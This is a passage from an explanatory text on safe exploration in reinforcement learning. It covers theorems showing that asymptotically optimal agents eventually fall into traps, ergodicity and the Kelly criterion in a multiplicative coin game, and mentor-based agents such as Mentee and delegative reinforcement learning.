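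For example, a robot might regularly come to a bridge with a loose plank and have a 1 percent chance of falling and being destroyed each time it steps on the plank. The situation is standing in front of the plank, the policy is to step on it, the number of steps is one, and ε is 1 percent. The fall becomes inaccessible if somebody repairs the plank or the robot loses its wheels. It remains accessible if the robot takes a different route but could still drive back to the bridge within some fixed number of steps.

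The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the robot steps on the plank only three times in its life, and consider a second environment that is identical except that the fourth step on the plank leads to Heaven. A program could simulate this environment too, so the robot must also be asymptotically optimal there. But it never takes the fourth step, so its experience and behavior are the same in both environments. In the second, it could obtain a value of 1 every time it stands in front of the plank, but its actual value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. Asymptotic optimality requires that gap to shrink to zero, so this is a contradiction. The same argument works for any finite number of tries, and Cohen and colleagues extend it by induction to policies that take several steps.

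Repeating the risk at every step lowers the robot's chance of survival to 37 percent after 100 steps on the plank, 0.004 percent after 1,000, and zero over infinitely many.

A second theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents. For it to apply, the situation must make up a positive share of all steps in the long run, and the result is that an event either happens or is no longer accessible that often. The theorem would not cover a danger the agent can reach only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on.

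When the event is "the agent is destroyed", the theorem implies that the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean, for example, that all future rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer have an effect. The event could also be harm to somebody else.

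The word "incapacitated" fits a robot that can no longer destroy itself because it has lost its wheels, but not one that is safe because somebody has repaired the bridge. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program either, since it never had the ability to destroy itself. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean a huge loss of general capacity, because so many ordinary objects and actions can be dangerous. This argument is not part of the proof, and the theorem allows a harmless outcome in which people remove every danger before the agent gets to it.

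Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in recoverable environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Leike had also noted that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it leads to a large reward. The theorem is stronger because it makes this precise for asymptotic optimality, which is much easier to achieve than low regret.

Cohen and colleagues also ran simulations in a 10 by 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave 1 point three quarters of the time. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. Thompson sampling and the two information-seeking agents, BayesExp and Inq, explored until they fell into traps, while an agent that left exploration to a mentor avoided them. The results are averages over 20 runs, and the agents only approximated their ideal policies, by planning six steps ahead. The experiment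 illustrates the danger, but the researchers chose the penalty and the number of traps.

### How much the theorem implies in practice

The theorem gives no time scale. The agent must try everything infinitely often, but the proof puts no limit on how long it may wait between tries. If the robot stepped on the plank only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would take about 10⁶⁹ steps to reach an even chance of falling. Agents that explore more often would fall sooner, but estimating when would require knowing how a particular algorithm schedules its exploration. Asymptotic optimality also sets no deadline by which the agent must perform well.

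The proof also depends on the agent being guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment. Such an agent must allow for environments that nobody believes in, such as one where the fourth step on a loose plank leads to eternal reward. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though he might have been missing out on something wonderful. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and keep jumping for as long as it could.

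Prior knowledge can therefore invalidate the argument. If the robot's designers exclude all environments in which planks lead to Heaven, the robot can stop testing the plank without violating its guarantee. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter objected similarly that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we can get optimal results without such exhaustive exploration. A co-author replied that we are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, possibly including good policies.

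Both points seem partly right. Knowledge of physics rules out the magical plank, but a chemist can't use it to determine whether a new compound is a useful drug or a poison. The chemist can, however, test the compound on cells first. Heaven or Hell is hopeless because the only informative experiment is the irreversible action itself. If each button had a reliable label, the agent could read it and choose correctly, and its regret would stay small in both environments. So an environment with traps can be learnable if the agent knows of safe tests that identify them. The theorem doesn't establish how often such tests exist.

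The No Heaven assumption can also fail. If people decided to give an agent nearly the maximum reward forever, and designed it to recognize this, it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues say this would amount to freezing its policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq would try everything even if the assumption were false.

### When the agent can recover

Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a possible environment and follows the best policy for it, does much better if there are no traps. Leike proves that its average regret per step shrinks to zero in any recoverable environment among its candidates.

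Leike's formal condition for recovery compares two agents. One follows the best policy from the start. The other follows any other policy for t steps and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from that point on shrinks to zero as t grows. In Heaven or Hell, the difference stays at 1 if the second agent presses the wrong button first.

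This condition also depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the worst mistake leads to ten steps without reward, after which everything is as before. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps account for 65 percent of the agent's value, no matter how long it has been running. The environment then fails the condition even though every mistake can be undone. With a factor of 0.9999, the ten steps would account for only 0.1 percent. The agent therefore needs a discount horizon that grows over time. If the horizon grows this way, the condition holds for every POMDP with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

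The discount horizon must not grow too fast relative to the agent's age. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore for a whole horizon at a time, so if the horizon were always a tenth of its age, the agent could lose a constant share of everything it had earned in each round of exploration. Leike suggests weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t. If the horizon is the number of steps until only 1 percent of the remaining weight is left, it is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step one million. It grows, but falls from 9 percent of the agent's age to 0.9 percent.

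Leike proves the regret bound for any agent whose expected shortfall shrinks to zero, as it does with Thompson sampling. The expected shortfall is the average of V*(h) − V(h) over possible histories. In a recoverable environment, earlier mistakes hardly affect what the agent can still obtain, so an agent that is nearly optimal from its current position does almost as well as one that was optimal all along. The result gives no rate at which the average regret falls.

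Thompson sampling's low regret in recoverable environments is consistent with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, who list it among the agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated. The exploration that leads to low regret in a recoverable environment leads the agent into traps in others, and the agent may not know which kind of environment it is in.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have high regret. Suppose it can choose between 1 point per step for ten steps followed by nothing, and half a point per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option has a value of 0.65 and the second a value of 0.5. The optimal agent therefore knowingly chooses the first option, and after a million steps it has 499,990 fewer points than the second would have given it. More learning would not prevent this, because the cause is the agent's short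 discount horizon.

### Letting the agent act on its prior

Another response is to give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. It updates these probabilities as it learns and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that is 99 percent sure the left button is good presses it. If it is wrong, its regret is still T, but it considers this unlikely enough to accept. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't apply to this agent because it doesn't have to try everything.

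They illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards beginning at step i. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at step 0 and returning to the first if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875. Never trying it has a value of 0.5, so the agent should explore.

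Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward is then 102/103, and trying it again has a value of at most 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. If the action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will never find out and will get half the reward it could from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable given the danger of exploration.

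Whether it is reasonable depends on the prior. Leike shows how bad a prior can be by constructing a "dogmatic prior". He picks any computable policy, however poor, and gives each possible environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to Hell the first time it does anything else. Suppose the prior gives the twins a total weight of 99 percent and the originals 1 percent. The agent then expects a value of at most 0.01 from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from the policy. While it obeys, each environment and its twin produce the same observations, so the twins keep their 99 percent weight whatever the agent observes.

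For example, an agent that earns 1 point for each bit it predicts correctly could be stuck with a policy that gets only every third bit right. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the agent never tries it because it expects to be punished forever if it did. Its policy still maximizes expected reward under its own prior.

A program that only makes predictions can recover from a bad prior. Leike notes that if the sequence is computable and not random, replacing one universal prior with another changes the number of errors by at most a constant. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable possibility, and the data arrive whatever the program predicts, so wrong hypotheses are eventually ruled out. No similar guarantee is possible for agents that use a universal prior, because an agent chooses which data it sees and can avoid the data that would correct it.

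Dogmatic priors are contrived, and their existence doesn't show that a sensible prior would lead to such behavior. Leike calls them unnatural, but he knows of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior and reports one failed attempt to find one. There is a positive result for a narrower class of problems. If the agent considers only finite MDPs in which every policy keeps leading back to every state, and its discount horizon keeps growing, the Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The result holds because these environments have no traps.

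When traps are possible, an agent can find it hard to tell whether its prior is good or dogmatic. An agent that refuses to step off a cliff and an agent that refuses to guess the value of a bit both avoid an action they have never tried, and neither will collect the evidence that would show whether it was right. In the forum discussion, the paper's co-author accepted that a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one. But he argued that almost every policy is optimal for some universal prior, so Bayesian optimality alone doesn't ensure the right balance.

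The necessary knowledge has to come from outside the agent. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents making a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. Kosoy points out that people already have the knowledge required for any task a person can do, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Designers can try to specify it formally, but much of it is complex and partly intuitive, so Kosoy finds it more attractive to involve a human while the agent learns.

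## When the average over many runs misdescribes a single run

An agent that knows all the odds can still ruin itself by maximizing the wrong average. Baumann and colleagues show this with a game in which an agent starts with $100 and repeatedly stakes a share of its money on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent of the stake, and tails takes away 40 percent.

If the agent stakes everything, each toss multiplies its money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of these factors is 1.05, so the expected value grows by 5 percent a round. If the agent starts with 100 dollars, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars. Their average is 110.25 dollars, but three of the four results are losses.

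A typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One head and one tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). To break even, a player needs heads in almost 56 percent of tosses. The chance of doing so is 14 percent in a game of 100 tosses and about 1 in 7,000 in a game of 1,000. The few players who manage it win so much that the average over all players keeps rising.

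An ensemble average is taken over many parallel runs, and a time average is taken over one long run. The expected value is an ensemble average over infinitely many players, and in this game almost no player's result is close to it.

### The stake with the best long-run growth

Suppose the agent always stakes the same share F of its money. Heads then multiplies its money by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F, so the typical growth factor per round is

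√((1 + 0.5F) · (1 − 0.4F)) = √(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

The growth factor is largest where the slope of the expression under the root, 0.1 − 0.4F, is zero. The best stake is therefore a quarter of the agent's money, which gives a growth factor of √1.0125, or growth of about 0.6 percent a round. Gamblers and investors call this rule the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

| Stake | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
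|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 25 million | 49,800 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | 5 × 10¹² | 100 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |

An agent that maximizes expected wealth stakes everything, although any stake above one half makes the typical player poorer.

### What a standard algorithm learns

A learning algorithm can only estimate the expected value from a limited number of games, so it might do better than this calculation suggests. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that also helped train ChatGPT. They trained a policy for 100,000 episodes and then had it play 100 games of 1,000 tosses each.

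The median player ended with $0.00025, about what a constant stake of 70 percent would produce. The mean was $115. Over a million games with the same policy, the mean rose to about $48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare winners. That is still a tiny fraction of the true expected value, which for a constant stake of this size is more than $10¹⁶.

The length and number of training episodes also matter. Baumann's *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning* describes a smaller test in which PPO trained on 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses each. Nine out of ten players then lost money over a game of 100 tosses, and all ten lost money over 1,000. Training on 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses each produced a winning policy.

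Every training episode starts with a fresh 100 dollars, so PPO searches for a policy that suits a player who can start over thousands of times and add up the results. Training on fewer, longer episodes helps because they contain almost no extremely lucky runs. Without those runs, the agent estimates the expected value less accurately and plays better as a result. With enough additional episodes, the lucky runs would reappear.

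### Why the delivery robot is a different case

The delivery robot, which has a 1 percent risk of destruction on the direct route, seems to have a similar problem. The direct route averages 89 points per trip (90 if the robot survives), and the safe route averages 80. The direct route looks better only because this comparison treats each trip as a separate episode that starts with a working robot.

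Over n trips, the expected total on the direct route is 90 · (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ), which equals 8,910 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ). On the safe route it is 80n.

| Trips | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 |

The safe route pulls ahead at the 23rd trip. If we compare the routes by time instead, it pulls ahead only after about 1,900 steps, because a safe trip takes 20 steps and a direct one takes 10. By then, a robot on the direct route has only a 15 percent chance of having survived.

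Maximizing the expected total therefore makes the robot take the safe route whenever its expected later rewards are large enough. The direct route adds 9.1 points per trip on average but also adds a 1 percent risk of losing all later rewards, so it is worth taking only if those rewards are expected to total less than 910 points. With a fixed number of trips, the best policy is to use the safe route until eleven trips remain, then switch to the direct route. If the owner can replace a destroyed robot for less than 910 points, the direct route is better on every trip, because destruction then loses only the points needed for the replacement.

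No such correction helps in the coin game, because the rewards already add up to the player's total winnings, and staking everything maximizes the expected total over any number of rounds.

The same difference appears in average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximizes expected reward per step over an endless run. The robot would take the safe route, because the average reward per step on the direct route falls to zero. In the coin game, the agent would still stake everything, because this method takes the expected value before letting time go to infinity.

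### When rewards are ergodic

Baumann and colleagues prove that the ensemble average and the time average agree under either of two sets of conditions. Both results apply to a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states and transition probabilities that never change. The reward may depend only on the action and the states before and after it.

- Rewards are *ergodic* if the agent can get from every state to every other, does not go through the states in a fixed cycle, and starts in each state with the same probability as it has of being there in the long run.
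- Rewards are *asymptotically ergodic*, meaning that the two averages agree in the limit, if there is no fixed cycle and every starting point eventually leads into the same set of states, within which the agent keeps moving around.

A cycle can make the ensemble average differ from the time average. A robot that alternates between loading for 0 points and unloading for 10 has a time average of 5, but if all runs begin with loading, the ensemble average at any given step is either 0 or 10. A small chance of having to repeat a step is enough to break the cycle.

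The coin game violates the conditions because each reward depends on earlier winnings. Including the player's wealth in the state solves that problem, but the state then never settles into a stable distribution. The state of a robot that has to travel as far as possible doesn't settle either, whereas a controller that keeps the water in a tank near a target level can meet the conditions.

Transition probabilities can also change over time. They can seem to change because other agents are learning or because the world is too complex for the agent to model, as in the big world hypothesis. The environment can also have separate parts. If a delivery robot may end up in either a small town or a big city, and the risk of destruction differs between them, a policy that maximizes the average over both may be best in neither. This is a problem only if the robot can't tell where it is, since otherwise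 a single policy can include a different route for each place. Finally, a trap such as the robot's destruction can make the average over many runs differ from the average over time in a single run.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the expected value can still be the right objective when they fail, as it is for the robot once all its trips count.

### Transforming the rewards

One remedy is to reward the agent for changes in an ergodicity transformation, a function of accumulated wealth whose changes have the same average over many runs as over one long run. In the coin game this function is the logarithm. At full stake, heads earns a reward of +0.405 and tails −0.511, however much money the agent has. The average is −0.053, so the reward now reflects the agent's long-run loss. At a quarter stake the average is +0.006.

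With these rewards, PPO learned a policy with a median result of 5,645 dollars. The results varied between training runs, and some agents got stuck staking nothing, which was still better than ordinary PPO.

If nobody knows how wealth develops, the agent can estimate the transformation from data. The method in the 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues is to record a run and fit a curve v(x) to the squared changes at each level of wealth x. The transformation is then the integral of 1/√v(x), which makes changes about equally large at every level. In the coin game, the typical change is proportional to x, so the transformation is again a logarithm. An agent trained with the learned transformation reached a median of 17,517 dollars.

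They also tried the method on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. It improved results slightly when the agent had to balance a longer pole on a cart. When a robot arm had to reach a target, only the agent with the transformation coped with a longer arm. These results don't show that a difference between the two averages caused the original problem, because transformed rewards may just be easier to learn from. The method also needs a complete run before it can compute anything, and its transformation ignores every part of the state except accumulated reward.

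In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) instead maximize a weighted average of expected reward and long-run growth. To estimate growth, they add up the rewards over a window of N steps and take the Nth root of the total, keeping its sign. For most weights, their algorithm had a higher median score than ordinary multi-step Q-learning at both balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft.

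Their theory assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other without getting into a fixed cycle. For ordinary rewards, which depend only on the state and action, this assumption already makes the two averages agree in the limit, so the improvement may have another cause. One possibility is that the method limits the influence of extreme rewards. With a window of two steps, for example, it counts a total of 100 as 10 and a total of 4 as 2.

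A third approach leaves the rewards unchanged and repeats the same bet several times within each training episode. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) gave agents a choice between multiplying their wealth by 1.2 for certain and a gamble that either doubled or halved it. Gambling maximizes expected wealth if the chance of halving is below 53 percent, but it maximizes long-run growth only if that chance is below 37 percent. Agents that made one decision per episode switched between the options when the chance of halving was near 53 percent, and repeating the bet moved the switching point towards 37 percent.

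In another test, agents chose what share of their wealth to invest. Success tripled the investment, and failure left a fifth of it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the Kelly criterion recommends investing 37.5 percent. Agents trained with one round per episode learned to invest either everything or nothing, while those with up to 20 rounds came close to the Kelly criterion.

This probably works for the same reason as Baumann's longer episodes. The agents in the investment test still received their total gain as the reward, and its expected value is highest at full investment whenever the odds are favorable. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate an agent's experience after enough repetitions. The correction depends on the lucky runs being too rare to appear in training.

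### Ergodic risk measures

Designers can also make an agent sensitive to bad outcomes by having it maximize a common measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes up to some cut-off. For a single trip on the direct route, the worst 5 percent of outcomes average 72 points, because one trip in 100 earns nothing and the others earn 90. The safe route earns 80, so the agent would choose it. The result depends on the cut-off the designer sets, because at 10 percent the direct route's figure rises to 81 and the agent would choose that route instead.

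Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that the usual ways to apply risk measures don't suit an agent that never stops learning. A static measure evaluates the result at a fixed time. If that time is finite, later observations have no effect, and if it is infinite, the agent needs unlimited memory. A nested measure calculates today's risk from tomorrow's, which keeps judgments consistent but prevents the agent from changing its mind about which of two options is riskier.

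They call a risk measure *ergodic* if the agent can compute it accurately from a limited window of recent experience and can revise it. One example is the average over time of the CVaR of the rewards. In their two-state experiments, agents moved to the safer state when the researchers made them more risk-averse, and changed states again when the reward distributions changed.

The proposal doesn't solve the coin game, because it requires the distribution of rewards to stabilize. It also assumes that in each environment the agent either can reach every state from every other state or eventually settles into a single set of states. A window of recent experience also does little to help a robot avoid destruction, because a working robot has never been destroyed.

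### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The coin game comes from ergodicity economics, a research program led by the physicist Ole Peters. Its proponents argue that people and firms should be modeled as maximizing the long-run growth of their wealth. Many economists object that the program's useful ideas are old and don't require ergodicity.

Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, gives each amount of wealth x a utility and selects the option with the highest expected utility. With logarithmic utility, it maximizes the same expression as before and recommends the same stake. Other utility functions lead to different stakes:

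| Utility | Best stake in the coin game | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | −5.1% |
| √x | 50% | 0 |
| log x | 25% | 0.6% |
| −1/x | 12% | 0.5% |

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) finds the same relationship for an investor who divides money between a stock fund and a safe asset. If μ is the fund's expected return, σ its volatility and r the safe return, the share of money in the fund that maximizes growth is (μ − r)/σ². Expected utility theory divides this share by the investor's risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Toda objects that growth maximization gives no answer when the investor also has an income and must decide how much to spend at each age. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization "with a new metaphysical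 justification".

Peters accepts the mathematical match but denies that the theories are the same. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) already called logarithmic utility mathematically equivalent but wholly different in concept. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) shows that the two theories agree only if the utility function is also the ergodicity transformation. Utility describes a person's preferences, while the transformation follows from how wealth changes. The transformation is logarithmic if gains and losses multiply wealth, and linear if they add or subtract fixed amounts. This leads to the testable prediction that the same person will be more cautious when gambles are multiplicative than when they are additive.

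An experiment by Meder and colleagues found more caution in multiplicative gambles. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives another explanation. Participants made 312 choices, but only ten randomly selected rounds determined their payment, which could not exceed about 560 dollars. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to evaluate, and people avoid risks they can't assess. *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) still counts such experiments as evidence that the theories make different predictions. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that their criticism remains unanswered.

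The two sides also disagree about what counts as a good choice. After 1,000 tosses, a player who stakes a quarter has a 96 percent chance of being ahead of one who stakes half. Peters and Adamou's criterion favors the quarter stake because this probability approaches 100 percent over time. But someone whose utility is √x gets a higher expected utility from the half stake, however long the game lasts, because the cases where it comes out ahead include much larger wins.

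Growth rates can also mislead over short periods. Doctor and colleagues compare two processes that each start with 10,000 dollars and run for three rounds. The first divides the money by 1,000 every round and leaves less than a cent. The second multiplies the money by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,001 digits. The second process has a lower average growth rate, but more than 99.9 percent of the time it ends with 10 million dollars. The first would need about 6,900 rounds to have an even chance of being ahead.

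Doctor and colleagues also reject the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, which may describe a single decision, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the average. The designer of the coin-game agent can therefore choose logarithmic rewards without taking a side in this dispute. Either theory leads to a quarter stake, but the designer still has to decide whether long-run growth is the right goal.

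Peters and Adamou accept an ensemble average when a group pools and shares its results. If two players in the coin game stake everything on separate coins and split their combined money equally after each round, their typical loss falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent a round. Three players typically gain 1.6 percent a round, more than any of them could alone, and with many players the gain approaches the expected 5 percent.

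## Guarantees for agents that can ask for help

The right objective can keep an agent from ruin if the agent knows the odds, but it doesn't help an agent that has yet to learn which of its actions are fatal. No algorithm can do well in every environment with traps, so a guarantee needs an additional assumption. Theorists assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, that it knows in advance what is safe, or that it can ask a mentor.

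### Assuming recovery or prior knowledge

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any mistake, and resets are one way to make this possible. In slot-machine problems, limiting the loss from a single pull has the same effect, because enough good pulls will make up for any bad one. Developers can make the assumption true by training the agent in a laboratory, but Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to meet new situations once it leaves.

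Researchers usually express prior knowledge as a constrained MDP, in which steps have costs as well as rewards and the agent must keep its expected total cost below a limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that an agent can find a policy within ε of the best in about S · A · H³ / ε² episodes if the policy may exceed the limit by ε. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, the agent needs about S · A · H⁵ / (ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the furthest below the limit that any policy can keep the expected total cost. With ten steps per episode (H = 10) and ζ = 0.1, that is 10,000 times as many episodes.

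To respect the limit while still learning, an agent normally has to start with a policy it knows to be strictly safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this assumption standard. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that such methods generally also need a bound on the cost of a single step, which lets the agent use its safety margin to explore. Suppose an episode costs at most 1, the limit is 0.1 and the known policy costs 0.05. The agent can then do anything in 5 percent of episodes and still meet the limit on average. This is acceptable if a cost of 1 means a scratch on the robot, but not if it means losing the robot.

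The required knowledge may also be missing. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that experts often can't put their safety constraints into words. *SB-TRPO* (2025) avoids the problem of safe exploration by requiring only the finished policy to be safe and assuming that accidents during training do no harm.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, also designed Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs or lets the mentor act.

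Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. It uses them to predict what the mentor would do over the next m steps and how much it would learn by watching. Its probability of handing over control is the sum of

1 / (m² · (m + 1)) · min(1, η · G / m)

over all lengths m and, for each length, over the m most recent starting points. G is the expected information gain in bits from m steps under the mentor, and η sets how readily Mentee asks. With η = 0.1, if Mentee expects to learn 2 bits from a single step, this adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the probability. The sum includes earlier starting points so that the mentor has some chance of staying in control for a whole burst of m steps. Otherwise Mentee might never see where a long path leads.

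Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, both with probability 1:

- The probability that Mentee hands over control shrinks to zero.
- In the limit, Mentee's expected discounted reward from its current position is at least as high as the mentor's would be from there.

The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among Mentee's candidates, that its initial uncertainty is finite and that its discount horizon stays bounded. The first guarantee holds because there is only a finite amount to learn, which is also why BayesExp and Inq explore less and less. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would detect if its own policy did worse.

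Neither guarantee ensures that the agent avoids traps. The second compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the same position, so a Mentee in Hell would satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe and Mentee could still destroy itself by generalizing badly while pursuing reward.

They tested Mentee in the 10 by 10 grid where the other agents explored until they fell into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. For each of the 100 squares, Mentee considered 15 sets of moves the mentor might choose from, so it started with about 391 bits of uncertainty about the mentor alone. It handed control to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of the three exploring agents. This mentor was easy to beat because it moved mostly at random, but an agent that only imitated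 it could not have done so.

A mentor could also watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognize every danger as it arises. But they suspect that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar, and that people would not recognize the danger if an agent tried them.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

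Kosoy measures regret from the start, so falling into a trap counts. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let a mentor choose an action and then observe the choice and its result. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state it

- never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and
- takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

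A sane mentor can still perform poorly. If all actions are safe, a mentor that chooses at random is sane, so an agent that always delegated to it could have high regret.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which combines a possible environment with a possible mentor policy. It then repeats these steps:

1. As in Thompson sampling, it draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps.
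2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

In Heaven or Hell, for example, the agent may sample the hypothesis that the left button is good. Under the other hypothesis, the mentor would never press the left button, so the agent delegates to the mentor. When the mentor presses a button, the agent learns which hypothesis is true.

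If γ is the discount factor and h = 1 / (1 − γ), Kosoy's bound on regret grows as h^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations grows as h^(1/4). For h = 100 million, the bounds are a million points of regret and 100 delegations, ignoring all other factors. But the regret bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this multiplies the regret bound by 1,000, so the bound is uninformative until h exceeds a trillion, even if all remaining factors are 1.

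The proof requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about every one, but a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

An agent with infinitely many states has to apply the mentor's advice to states the mentor never saw. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers and assume *local generalization*, which means that advice from a nearby state is almost as good as advice for the current one. If π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state after action a, then

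‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The left side is the largest difference the borrowed action can make to the probability of any set of next states. The right side is the distance between the two states multiplied by a constant L. Both actions on the left are taken in s, so the condition allows the environment to respond very differently in s and s′. If the mentor would take the same action in both states, the left side is zero.

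The agent contains an ordinary learning program that proposes an action at each step. The agent then finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is further from the current state than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random moments, but only to train the learning program.

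Suppose a robot keeps coming to gaps in the ground and can cross each one or take a detour. The state is the width of the gap, so all states lie on a line. The mentor crosses gaps of up to 5 cm, and the threshold is 1 cm.

| Step | Gap | Proposal | Nearest record with this action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 cm | Cross | None | The robot asks, and the mentor crosses |
| 2 | 2.6 cm | Cross | 2.0 cm | The robot crosses without asking |
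| 3 | 8.0 cm | Cross | 2.0 cm | The robot asks, and the mentor takes the detour |
| 4 | 7.5 cm | Detour | 8.0 cm | The robot takes the detour without asking |
| 5 | 7.6 cm | Cross | 2.0 cm | The robot asks, and the mentor takes the detour |
| 6 | 4.6 cm | Cross | 2.0 cm | The robot asks, and the mentor crosses |
| 7 | 5.4 cm | Cross | 4.6 cm | The robot crosses without asking |

At step 5 the robot asks, although it has just seen a similar gap, because the mentor has never crossed one like it. At step 7 it makes the mistake of crossing when the mentor would have taken the detour. Local generalization limits the harm. If L is 0.01 per centimeter, crossing here adds at most 0.8 percentage points to the risk of a fall.

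### The three reductions

Plaut and colleagues prove their theorem by turning an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three steps, which they call reductions. An example is a run of a million steps in which one number describes each state, L = 1, and the learning algorithm would disagree with the mentor at most ten times if it were given the right answer after every step.

The first reduction limits feedback by giving the program the answer only at randomly chosen steps, about 31,600 in this case, or one in 32. The program therefore takes about 32 times as long to correct itself, and the expected number of disagreements rises to at most 316.

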